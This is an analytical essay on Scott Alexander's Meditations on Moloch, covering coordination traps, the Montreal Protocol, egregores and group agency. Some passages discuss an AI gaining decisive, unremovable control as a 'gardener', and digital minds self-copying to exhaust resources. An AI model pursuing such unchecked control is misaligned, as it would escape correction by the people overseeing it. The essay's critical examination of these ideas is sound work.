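Even in theory, markets do not always select the firms that maximize profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys work on the question. In a simple model with fixed prices, the most profitable firms reinvest their earnings, grow fastest and come to dominate. In a real market, however, prices change as one kind of firm grows, and this can change which kind is more profitable. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that the process may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

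Selection can also work against the owners' own goal. Dutta and Radner, whose work the survey describes, showed that owners who want the most valuable stream of payments from a firm will keep only a limited reserve in it, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Owners who leave more money in the firm get less out of it, but their firm is more likely to last. The firms that survive longest may therefore be ones that served their owners less well.

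Investors can lose out for a similar reason. If over-optimistic investors push up stock prices, rational investors may spend more now and save less. The rational investors' share of total wealth then shrinks until the optimists own nearly everything. Blume and Easley found that this can happen when people cannot trade on every possible future event. When they can, and all of them are equally patient, those with correct beliefs win. These results come from mathematical models, so we cannot infer from them how often real markets select the wrong firms or investors.

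Alexander's island example also depends on the population soon reaching the limit of its food. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially while food production grows only linearly, so poverty must eventually stop population growth. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, accepts the logic but disputes the premises. Premodern farming populations grew slowly, and a plague, invasion or new technique could arrive before they ran out of land. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. Malthus wrote when deaths in Britain were falling but births did not fall until later, and he mistook the resulting growth for the normal pattern. Devereaux expects world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

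Continuous growth does not quite rule out that earlier populations were always at their limit, because they would also have grown if the limit kept rising. Devereaux himself sees Malthus's pattern in some places, most clearly in the rise in European wages after the Black Death.

He also argues that life can improve even if food per person does not increase. People in two societies may both eat 3,000 calories a day, but those in one have tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while those in the other live in thatched huts, have no pottery and fetch water from a well. Competition would remove the pottery only if people without it survived better or raised more children. The rats lost their art because it took time away from looking for food. If they had sung while they foraged, and singing had not hurt their survival or breeding, competition would not have removed it.

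## The Moloch essay, its argument and the objections

The rats who lost their art appear in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander published in July 2014. He uses many kinds of traps, including the polluted lake and the country of electric shocks, to argue that competition will eventually destroy everything people value unless a single power comes to rule all the competitors.

The essay takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem *Howl*. In the Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers sacrifice children. *Moloch's bargain*, a 2025 Language Log blog post, traces Ginsberg's use of the name to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* and counts the word 39 times in the second part of the poem. Ginsberg's Moloch is a monster made of prisons, banks, factories and armies. Many critics take it to stand for capitalism. Alexander thinks that is a large part of the meaning but not all of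 it.

Alexander reads Ginsberg's poem as an answer to the question of who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He raises the question through an exchange in *Principia Discordia*, a comic religious text, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt one another although everybody hates it. She replies that they should stop, and Alexander asks why they don't. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch. Alexander does not believe in the demon, but he thinks that picturing someone in charge helps readers notice that nobody controls the system.

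### Fourteen cases under one name

Alexander gives fourteen examples. They involve at least six mechanisms, and a remedy for one would often do nothing for another.

| Mechanism | Alexander's cases | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma** | The prisoner's dilemma; parents who both take jobs to outbid other families for houses near good schools; arms races; governments that cut taxes and rules to attract business | An enforceable agreement |
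| **Escalation** | The dollar auction | A warning before anyone bids |
| **Commons** | The fish farms | A limit on pollution |
| **Selection** | The rats; clothing makers who would go bankrupt if they paid better wages; farmers who displaced foragers; cancer | A change in who survives |
| **Failure to switch together** | Employers and students who rely on the prestige of colleges; scientists and journals that keep using weak methods | A common date for the change |
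| **Lobbying and elections** | Subsidies to corporations; an unpopular Congress | New rules on how politicians raise money and win votes |

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay what he bid. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob then bids a dollar. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents. Bob then faces a similar choice, and the bids can climb far above a dollar. José Luis Ricón, who answered Alexander case by case on his blog Nintil in 2015, points out that one person can prevent this by explaining the rules beforehand. An explanation would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by defecting however well he understands the game.

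Alexander put corporate subsidies at roughly $100 billion a year in the United States and knew of nobody who defended them on principle. Ricón replies that the companies and their employees want them. A reformer therefore has to defeat opponents who would lose money, rather than help people do what they all want. Houses near good schools are a similar case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), describes the second income that families earn to compete for these houses as going to landowners, who have no reason to want the competition to end.

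Alexander reports that 9 per cent of Americans approved of Congress, while 62 per cent of those who knew who represented them approved of that person. These figures are compatible because a voter can dislike what Congress does as a whole and still like a member who wins favours for her district.

Scientists may not even need to switch all at once. A commenter on the essay suggested that any scientist could start praising colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average and criticizing those whose methods are laxer. She would lose little by doing this, and if enough scientists did it, lax work would stop bringing an advantage.

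Ricón objects that Alexander treats ignorance, bad incentives and the quirks of the human brain as one enemy. For example, Alexander describes looking down on Las Vegas from a tall building and seeing a magnificent waste that no philosophy would endorse. Ricón attributes most of this to biology, since many people enjoy gambling. He thinks that listing so many problems together makes each look bigger than it is, and that Alexander uses familiar problems, which people often know how to solve, to lead readers to a few that nobody has solved.

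The objection narrows the evidence for Alexander's argument but does not refute it. He needs cases in which competitors give up something they value to win. The rats and the arms races are such cases, though the dollar auction, as Ricón notes, is not.

### The argument

Alexander's reasoning has five steps:

1. People or groups who compete for something, such as profit or territory, get chances to gain an advantage by giving up something they all value.
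2. Those who take such a chance prevail, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up about as competitive as before, but without the thing they gave up.
3. Four restraints slow this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination.
4. Technology creates new chances to trade values for advantage, and it weakens the restraints.
5. Only a single dominant power that shares human values can therefore end the process.

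### Whether those who give up a value prevail

Ricón thinks that Alexander's pessimism depends on assuming people are entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the conclusion. This could mean that people value somebody else's money at 5 per cent of their own. On that reading, Ricón's claim fails in the two main examples used so far. Cutting the drivers' break brings Harbour 20 and costs Hill 30, whatever Hill does, so Harbour's owners would keep the long break only if they valued Hill's profit at two-thirds of their own or more. A fish farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 between them, so he would have to value their money at about 30 per cent of his own before he left it on.

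A little altruism achieves more when the harm is spread over more people. With 10,000 farms on the lake and the same damage to each, 3 per cent would be enough. It also achieves more when it leads people to change the rules. Suppose one farmer could get all thousand farms to sign an enforceable pact, but only by giving up $1,000 worth of his time. Clean water would bring him $700 in the first month, so he would not bother if he looked no further ahead and cared only about himself. But the other farms would gain $699,300 between them, which is worth almost $35,000 to him if he values their money at 5 per cent of his own. Ricón takes a similar view, that people need only a little concern for others to start building institutions, which then change everyone's incentives.

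Rivals sometimes stop competing without much altruism. Ricón quotes the PayPal founder Peter Thiel, who recalled that many of his colleagues worked 100-hour weeks to beat a rival, X.com. In 2000 the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms, partly because both feared a financial crash. Ricón admits that Thiel may have idealized the story. A merger also leaves customers with one fewer choice, so ending a race this way can harm them.

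Evidence that governments lower their standards to compete for business is mixed. Ricón cites research that found some weakening of labour protection in some countries, but no general race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification. He was also hopeful about arms races, because nuclear stockpiles were shrinking and the United States was spending a smaller share of its income on defence. That example is weaker now, because world military spending rose in each of the ten years to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

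Mowshowitz makes the broadest case against the second step. He argues that the world would look different if it were true. Companies do not keep poisoning coffee, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, capitalists often pay more than the minimum wage, and almost all the cells in a human body are not cancerous. He does not think luck can explain so many good outcomes.

He suspects that people who despair are imagining perfect competition, in which many firms sell identical goods, anyone can enter the market, and buyers know everything about products and prices. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm has no money left for anything except survival. Few real markets are close to this, so most firms can act on some values that don't increase their profits.

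This is good evidence against the belief that competition has already ruined everything, or soon will. It is weaker evidence against Alexander's argument, because he agrees that people still have art, love and science, and attributes this to the four restraints. Mowshowitz accepts that past success would offer no protection against an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) or another extremely powerful optimizer.

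### Whether a lost value is gone for good

Alexander writes at one point that the sacrificed value is "gone forever". If that were true, even a slow process would eventually destroy everything, because losses would accumulate. The ozone layer is a counterexample, since it has been recovering after countries agreed to phase out most of the chemicals that depleted it.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. As with the fish farms on the lake, a country that gave up CFCs paid to replace them, while the whole world shared the benefit.

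Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption. It also restricted members' trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose that staying out saves a country 30 but costs it 1 in lost trade for every member. With ten members, the country is 20 better off outside, but with forty it is 10 worse off. Such a rule can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which countries want to join once enough others have. Poorer countries also got extra time, and later money, to comply.

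Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Enforcement also faced a serious test in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

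The agreement had advantages that other agreements lack. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes and sell those instead. Replacing fossil fuels affects far more of the economy. The agreement's success shows that nearly two hundred governments can reverse such a loss without a ruler above them, though it doesn't show that every such loss can be reversed.

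Ozone also forms again naturally once there is less chlorine in the air, whereas an extinct species does not return. The cod off Newfoundland are an intermediate case, since the stock stayed small for decades after Canada closed its main fishery there in 1992. A value may also be hard to recover if nobody remembers it, as with the missions of the law schools whose applicants had never thought about anything except rank. Alexander's argument would be easier to defend if he claimed only that some losses are permanent and that these accumulate.

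### Four restraints

Alexander himself asks why life is as good as it is if his first two steps are right. Part of his answer is that people have spare resources, or slack, as the first rats on the island did. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's phrase "dream time" for the present, which he regards as an unusually rich period that will not last.

Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, because a slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. Alexander relies on the historian John Moes, who argued that many slave owners in the ancient world paid wages and sold slaves their freedom because this was profitable, and that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient. Ricón replies that most economic historians now follow Robert Fogel, who found it efficient. If they are right, physical limits did little to protect those slaves, and slavery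 ended because its opponents had the law and an army on their side. Ricón takes some comfort from this, because it means people can abandon a practice they think is wrong even when it is profitable.

The third restraint is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans and competes fiercely with other plantations. It cannot let the coffee get much worse, because Americans would stop buying it, and it cannot treat its workers too badly, because they would leave. He then describes four changes that would break this protection:

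- The owners discover a pesticide that increases the crop but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know about it.
- After a baby boom there are five workers for every job, so the owners can cut wages without losing staff.
- Somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people do.
- The plantation occupies the habitat of a rare bird, which matters to neither the customers nor the workers.

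Ricón answers that an independent laboratory, the government or consumers will eventually find out about the pesticide, and that customers can then sue. How well this deters the owners depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose the pesticide adds $20,000 a year to profits and discovery would cost the owners $200,000. If they care only about money, they will use it when the chance of discovery in a given year is below 10 per cent. Better inspection can raise the chance above that level. Ricón accepts that Americans would find it hard to sue poor farmers in another country.

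Inspection would not help with the robot, because nobody is hiding anything. Customers get the coffee they want, and the owners no longer need the workers. Ricón suggests that customers who cared could buy coffee certified as picked by people, though he thinks it would probably be better for the workers to find other jobs. These suggestions depend on customers who will pay extra to help strangers or on other employers who still need people, and the coffee market guarantees neither. The bird needs legal protection, which Ricón says is what laws are for.

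Laws belong to the fourth restraint, coordination, which Alexander considers the only good one. He defines it broadly as an agreement plus a way to enforce it. Governments provide both, and so do students who shun classmates for cheating. But the people who run these institutions also compete for jobs and status, so the institutions can fall into coordination traps themselves.

### What technology does to the restraints

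Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints on destructive competition. Stimulants could keep slaves awake, and satellite tracking could stop them from running away. Robots could break the link between profit and workers' welfare, eventually in every kind of work. Politicians could win votes with better propaganda instead of better policies. The internet helps people organize, but also helps them build markets that no government can shut down.

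His discussion of population shows most clearly how a restraint might fail. Quiverfull is a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. According to one of its articles, if members started as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple, while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is roughly right. With eight children per couple, each generation is four times as large as the last, so 2 people in every 100 become 8, then 32, then 128, while the other 98 stay at 98. Members would then be 57 per cent of the total.

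But according to the same article, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement lost children at that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight would remain in it, and each generation would be a fifth smaller than the last. Humans also reproduce slowly, because a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs many years of care. Alexander worries that digital minds would escape both limits. A program can copy itself quickly, and the copies have the same goals as the original, so minds that wanted to multiply could use up all the spare resources before anyone else reacted.

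Ricón doubts that this must end badly. He argues that laws could constrain digital minds as they constrain people, and he sees a long-term tendency for true beliefs to replace false ones. The argument about laws depends on the enforcers staying stronger than the digital minds, which Alexander doubts. Ricón does not claim to have a solution, and he sets aside competition among digital minds and badly designed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as the two hard problems that remain once people have dealt with the ordinary ones.

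Technology can also strengthen restraints. Chemists who invented substitutes for CFCs made it cheaper to cooperate, and instruments that could detect a banned gas in the air made it harder to cheat. Alexander mentions only a few such gains and does not estimate whether they are likely to outweigh the losses. His fourth step is a forecast that his examples make plausible but cannot prove.

### A gardener for the universe

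Alexander calls the opposite of a trap a garden, in which one gardener decides what grows where. He considers monarchy as a way to create one. A king who had permanently won every competition would not need to sacrifice anything to win, so he could do what was best. But Alexander recognizes that the king might be Stalin, and he calls the choice between tyranny and disorder a really hard problem.

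Several readers objected that no king has ever been in that position. A ruler competes with people who would like to replace him and depends on generals, officials and other supporters, as even Stalin depended on the army and the party. One reader cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, which argues that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in how many supporters they have to satisfy to keep power. Ricón adds that kings compete with one another. For example, a small kingdom beside a country with very low taxes would be under pressure to cut its own.

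Alexander himself makes a similar point about a plan to wall off one well-run society. Foreign armies, diseases, ideas and products would still reach it, and it would have to spend more and more on defence or join the competition. He concludes that the gardener must rule the whole universe. He takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the idea that a self-improving machine might get so far ahead that no rival could catch up. If it shared human values, it could protect them permanently.

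The readers' objection applies less to such a machine, because it might not need generals or officials. But if it needed nobody's support, nobody could remove it, and its makers would not get a second attempt if they had given it the wrong values.

The appeal of this gamble depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose that continued competition would preserve a share *f* of everything people value, while a gardener would preserve all of it with the right values and none of it with the wrong ones. If *p* is the chance that the values are right, the gardener preserves a share *p* on average, so it is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *f*. Alexander thinks that competition will eventually leave nothing, which makes *f* zero and almost any gardener worth the risk. Someone who thought that competition would preserve 80 per cent would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the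 gardener's values were right. The case for the gardener therefore depends on the claim that competition destroys all value rather than some of it, which the ozone layer and Mowshowitz's examples make doubtful.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He notes that Alexander begins by describing a hard choice between Stalin and Moloch but ends up willing to risk Stalin. Before accepting this, Carlsmith would want to know how much good values hinder those who hold them in a competition, how well beings smarter than humans would coordinate, and where existing markets would lead if nobody restrained them. On coordination, he reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fears about AI are among Alexander's starting points, generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid such traps. Carlsmith returned to the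 question about good values in a public talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), where he separates several versions of it and looks for ways good values might be inherently disadvantaged.

Carlsmith is also uneasy about the wish to install a gardener over the universe. People who fear a hostile AI often describe it as greedy for power and determined to control everything. Someone who wants to install a gardener wants just as much control, and differs from the AI only in what the control is for. Carlsmith does not think this makes the two equally bad, and he shares the concern about AI. But people have learned to be wary of anyone who seeks that much power for a good cause, partly from failed attempts to plan economies and cities, and above all from the dictators of the twentieth century. Rights, pluralism, and checks and balances are partly a response to that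 experience. He argues that people can easily miss these lessons if they picture the world as a contest between agents with different goals, in which all that matters is whether the right one wins.

He accepts some controls. He thinks that building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal and that governments are right to regulate nuclear weapons, and he would apply the same reasoning to AI if it fits. Rules like these forbid one dangerous activity and leave people free to compete in other ways, as the Montreal Protocol did, so they do not require a gardener. A defender of Alexander could answer that every one of these rules has to hold. If the world depended on twenty such agreements, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of lasting the century, the chance that all twenty would last would be only about 82 per cent.

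## Egregores, or groups described as if they had minds

Alexander's Moloch personifies competition in general. Some writers who use the name also personify particular groups and shared ways of thinking, which they call egregores. They describe a company, a nation or a conspiracy theory as if it were a being with its own interests.

### From angels to companies

The word *egregore* comes from the Greek *egrēgoros*, "wakeful". In the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, the wakeful ones are the Watchers, a class of angels. They do not arise from any human group. The French esoteric writer René Guénon credited a nineteenth-century occultist, Éliphas Lévi, with first using the word for a collective being. Guénon complained that Lévi had justified this use by deriving the word from the Latin *grex*, or flock.

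Occultists disagreed about how far an egregore depends on its members. Guénon thought it was only an extension of the individuals in the group. He described a force that all members, past and present, contribute to, so older and larger groups have more of it. *Meditations on the Tarot*, a Christian esoteric work, called egregores demons that nations produce by their collective will and imagination. The writer Joscelyn Godwin warned that a group could use its egregore as an ally only in return for endless devotion.

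*Egregores*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses the word without its magical meaning. It defines an egregore as a collective of people that seems to act like a being in its own right, such as "America" or "Microsoft". Such a collective often acts against the interests of individuals, including its own members, so the entry compares it to a predator or parasite. The entry leaves open whether an egregore has a mind, but notes that a human mind is also a collective, of neurons.

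A version of AI Alignment Forum's *Egregores* from October 2023 does not mention Moloch, but by May 2026 the entry also called Moloch an egregore, one made up of all coordination failures. This blurs a useful distinction between organized groups and coordination traps. Microsoft's employees know that they belong to it, and they recruit new staff and teach them its ways, whereas the fish farmers can ruin their lake without ever having met or thinking of themselves as a group. The farmers' trap is also separate from every other trap, since installing filters on all their farms would not lengthen the bus drivers' breaks.

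Egregores and coordination traps also call for different remedies. People in a coordination trap would welcome an enforceable way out, whereas members of a nation or movement may want it to continue even if it harms them. Some cases, such as Alexander's country of electric shocks, are both. Everyone there would like to escape, but the citizens also share a set of rules and kill anyone who rejects them.

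### How a group can seem to have a mind

Some ideas spread because people are likely to pass them on, whether or not they are true or useful. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that people copy from one another, by analogy with a gene.

Suppose a chain letter asks each reader to send it to ten people, and one reader in twelve obeys. A hundred senders then produce about 83 new ones, and the letter slowly dies out. Then somebody adds a line threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, and one reader in eight obeys. A hundred senders now produce 125 new ones, and after ten rounds the new version has about 930 senders and the old one about 16. The letter does nobody any good, and whoever added the threat may have meant it as a joke.

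Complicated ideas are harder to pass on. If an idea has twenty parts and people copy each part correctly 95 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of the copies are complete. Each person who holds the idea must pass it to nearly three others, on average, to produce one complete copy. One commenter on the forum gave a similar reason for doubting that ideas could evolve into anything very intricate. Writing helps, because a church with a scripture or a company with a manual makes fewer copying mistakes. If people copy each part correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, about 98 per cent of the copies are complete.

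Loyalty and punishment keep people in a group once they have joined. If someone leaves a church or a political party, her friends there may shun her to prove their own loyalty. Selection can also make a group look more fanatical. Suppose a club has 50 devoted members and 50 lukewarm ones, and each year it adopts a demanding new rule that drives out half of the remaining lukewarm members. After three years, about six lukewarm members are left, and the devoted share has risen from 50 to 89 per cent, although nobody has become more devoted.

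Roles also outlast the people who fill them. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, tenant farmers losing their land hear that the bank is a monster that men made but cannot control, and that every man in it hates what it does. Ordinary management can produce this result. A loan officer has rules to follow when a borrower stops paying. If he refuses, his manager replaces him, and the next officer has the same rules and the same manager. The bank's entire staff could change over thirty years without any change in how it treats borrowers.

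### The worship of prestige

Sarah Constantin's *Ra* (2016) describes an egregore that she named after the Egyptian sun god. Ra is a habit of mind in which people admire prestigious institutions without asking what they are for. Constantin summarizes it as "the drive to idealize vagueness and despise clarity". She warns readers that the essay is very speculative and a piece of mythmaking.

She distinguishes Ra from coordination problems, in which people follow their own interests. Under Ra, people give up things they value to please an institution that seems more legitimate than they are. For example, they avoid challenging regulators even when the legal risk is small. A firm that avoided a 1 per cent chance of a £20,000 fine by giving up a product worth £100,000 would save only £200 on average.

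Constantin's evidence comes mainly from her own life and her friends'. She was once angry with a colleague for trying to sell a product to large drug companies, because he did not seem to be in awe of them. For a while she also thought she could not find out what it cost to equip a biology laboratory, because only people with the right credentials would know.

This anger could help the habit spread. A newcomer who asks what a department is for may get a vague answer, and then a hostile one if she persists. She learns to stop asking, and years later she may be just as impatient with the next newcomer. Nobody needs to intend this, and the habit can continue after everyone who started it has retired.

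Constantin thinks that Ra usually appears after an institution's founders have gone, because people can get by with vague aims only when the institution already produces something valuable. Her main historical example is Thomas Lamont, a banker at J.P. Morgan who arranged large loans to militarist Japan and to Mussolini's Italy. In her account, Lamont defended both governments with sincere indignation, apparently because he assumed that people who were gaining power must be good. Like the council that can keep using a bad measure of punctuality, a successful bank has enough slack to survive such mistakes for years.

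Vagueness about purpose can make an institution more open to proxy capture, even though proxy capture depends on exact figures. A commenter on the essay observed that people under Ra's influence love some numbers, such as university rankings, and want their institution to come first without knowing what the numbers mean. If members cannot say what their institution is for, they will also find it hard to explain why a ranking is wrong.

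Other commenters doubted that Ra is a single thing. One preferred existing terms such as the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one way is good in others, and thought it explained Lamont well. Another pointed out that governments, universities and large corporations have plenty of Ra and hold most of the world's power, so some Ra may help large organizations work. Constantin herself warned that people who describe egregores in poetic language usually make them too broad.

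She also thinks that Ra is easy to overcome, because it disappears when people say plainly what they want and why. When a commenter asked why it was still so common, she answered that people have to see it first, which is hard. This makes the idea hard to test by asking people about themselves, since she expects few of them to recognize it. A better test would be to compare what institutions give up with the risks they avoid, though an institution may also be overcautious because it has misjudged the risk.

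### Valentine's claim that the takeoff has begun

In March 2022, a member of the forum who writes as Valentine made a much larger claim in a post called *We're already in AI takeoff*. AI takeoff usually means a period in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Valentine argued that it has already started, running on human minds instead of computers. He called the results superintelligences, gave examples including communism, Nazism, the flat-earth movement and the conspiracy theory QAnon, and said that most of them are not on our side. He said this required no ghost or spirit, because if a person's intelligence is only the workings of a brain, the workings of a crowd can be an intelligence too.

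Valentine argues that movements compete for money, land, political power and above all people's minds, and that the internet has intensified this competition. The movements that hold on to people best are the ones that survive. He thinks many do this by keeping people dazed and out of touch with the physical world. People are easier to steer when they think only about what they are supposed to believe than when they are doing something like fixing a leaking pipe, which forces them to notice what works.

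He thinks people need the same alertness to see the dangers of AI clearly, so he expects these movements to develop defences against that alertness, which lead intelligent people to work at dismissing the danger. He concludes that trying to align AI, or make it do what people want, is hopeless while the researchers are under such influences. He thinks people should first sort out their own thinking and help better patterns to spread, and he regards the birth of science as an early success in doing so.

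Scott Alexander was not convinced. In his reply, he listed six people who he thought had contributed most to AI alignment and said they had all worked mostly on concrete questions. As far as he knew, none of them had focused on fighting egregores. People who pursued more exotic rationality training seemed to him to achieve less and to quarrel among themselves. Valentine agreed with that last point and said he had seen it happen. Others objected that some of the six, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written a great deal about how to think.

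Another commenter suggested in reply to Alexander that the successful researchers were the ones who had escaped the influences Valentine described. This could be true, but the same explanation would fit any list of successful people. To test it, someone would have to identify who had escaped before finding out who succeeded.

One reader raised the case of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They read more news than most people do, yet it does not seem to harm their judgment. Valentine replied that forecasters, unlike astrologers, are protected because a clear prediction either comes true or doesn't. His reply implies that people should think more clearly wherever they get quick, definite feedback. Most psychologists would expect the same without believing in egregores, which Valentine also calls hypercreatures.

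A commenter also doubted the proposed remedy, arguing that no movement had ever succeeded by first freeing people from society's bad ideas, and that those who tried usually ended up with worse ones. When someone offered the Scientific Revolution as a counterexample, the commenter replied that its leaders had wanted to know how objects fall and had developed better ways of thinking in the process of finding out.

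Several people also questioned the connection with AI, arguing that no popular movement wants what a misaligned AI would want, so reforming movements might not change the AI's goals. Valentine accepted this but said that what matters is whether existing movements and companies will lead people to build such an AI. He expected the AI to be as much of a shock to those movements and companies as to everyone else.

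### What would separate the claim from ordinary sociology

Valentine asks why Americans still have to work out their own income tax when technology could make it easy. He thinks lobbying is only part of the answer, because the head of TurboTax, a business that sells tax software, would lose his job if he stopped serving the hypercreature. But directors who want profits would replace him even if there were no hypercreature, and lobbyists work for whoever pays them. If this ordinary explanation is right, the lobbying should soon fade once a new law leaves no company with anything to gain from complicated tax returns. An organized campaign that continued for years among people with no money, habit or party loyalty at stake would be evidence against it.

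A stricter test would look at how a movement responds to something new. Suppose critics present ten branches that have no contact with one another with an argument nobody has heard before. If members are just thinking for themselves and copying what works, the first answers should vary, many should be poor, and a good one should spread only where people can hear it. If all ten branches immediately gave the same effective answer, although no leader had planned it and nothing in their shared teaching suggested it, these ordinary mechanisms would not be enough to explain the agreement.

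Valentine does not seem to expect anything like this. In the comments he says hypercreatures have very little foresight, and Moloch plans only through people. A sociologist could agree with both claims. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call these patterns and how strong they are.

The name may still be useful to someone who knows all this. In *But actually, egregores*, a blogger already understood how competition for attention makes social media addictive, but he changed his habits only when he began to picture the process as a monster that might get him. Blaming a monster also made it easier to forgive his health insurer's staff. He admits that the idea is easy to abuse by seeing agents where there are none, and that it is itself an infectious meme.

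Valentine thinks cultural influences are powerful enough to defeat technical work on AI until people deal with them. This claim does not depend on what the influences are called. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing groups that work on the same technical problem with similar skills and funding but under different pressure from employers or political movements. If the groups under heavy pressure solved the problem about as often as the others, his claim would look much weaker.

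## Whether Moloch, egregores and institutions are agents

Valentine calls movements superintelligences, and Alexander names competition after a god. Anyone who wants to change such things has reason to ask whether they are agents that pursue goals. A council that fines bus companies for short breaks should expect the companies to look for ways around the fine, perhaps before it takes effect. It needs to expect the same of the trap the companies are in only if that trap is also an agent.

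### Two standards for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts something as an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the "intentional stance", which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that an observer can tell whether something passes this test without knowing whether it really has beliefs, so some computers pass whether or not they are conscious.

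Attributing a goal to something passes the test only if it predicts behaviour better than an ordinary causal explanation does. Anyone who knows that water runs downhill can predict that a river blocked by a landslide will rise until it flows over, so saying that the river wants to reach the sea doesn't improve the prediction. They can also predict that the river will lie in a hollow for centuries when a climb of two metres would let it out, whereas a walker who wanted to reach the sea would climb.

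For the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, agency also depends on a thing's internal states. On their account, an agent has some states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on the two together. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there. List treats successful prediction as good evidence that something has such states, whereas Dennett treats it as all there is to agency.

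Neither standard requires a brain, so a company could meet both. List argues that some do. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and if no other explanation works as well, we have a provisional reason to think that firms really are agents. He compares this to believing in gravity because physical explanations depend on it. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people, since treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent wouldn't help us understand them.

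Another philosopher, Anthony Quinton, thought that all such talk was shorthand. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. This reading is often right, but it can't be right when a group holds a view that most of its members reject.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) discusses a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

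| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge B** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views are not. Two of the three judges accept that there was a contract and two accept that the defendant broke it, yet two also think he isn't liable. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the court counts the judges' votes on liability, the defendant wins, but the court contradicts its own majority findings. If it votes on the other two questions and applies the law to the results, its reasoning is consistent and the defendant loses, although most of the judges think he should win.

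In another of Pettit's examples, a group makes a decision that every member opposes. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy equipment that protects them from electric shocks. They agree that they should do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can all bear the loss of pay. The first worker doubts that the equipment works, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third thinks the loss of pay is too much to bear, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has two votes in its favour, so a group that votes on the conditions will buy the equipment.

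Here an institution literally pursues something nobody in it wants. The workers did not do it for a bonus, they have no rival, and nobody who disagreed has left. The group decided through its own procedure and will now act on that decision by ordering the equipment.

The workers could avoid this by voting on the purchase directly, and a group that met only once might well do so. Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose cannot always do this, because their past decisions accumulate. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else.

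| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| **Member B** | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| **Member C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | No | Yes | Yes |

Each party member's own budget balances, but the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes. Pettit thinks voters would laugh at the party. It could reverse one of its earlier votes, but if it did that every time, nobody would believe its promises. So it will often have to decide a new question by its past commitments, whatever most of its members now think. Pettit calls this collectivizing reason.

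Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions if it gives every member equal weight and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

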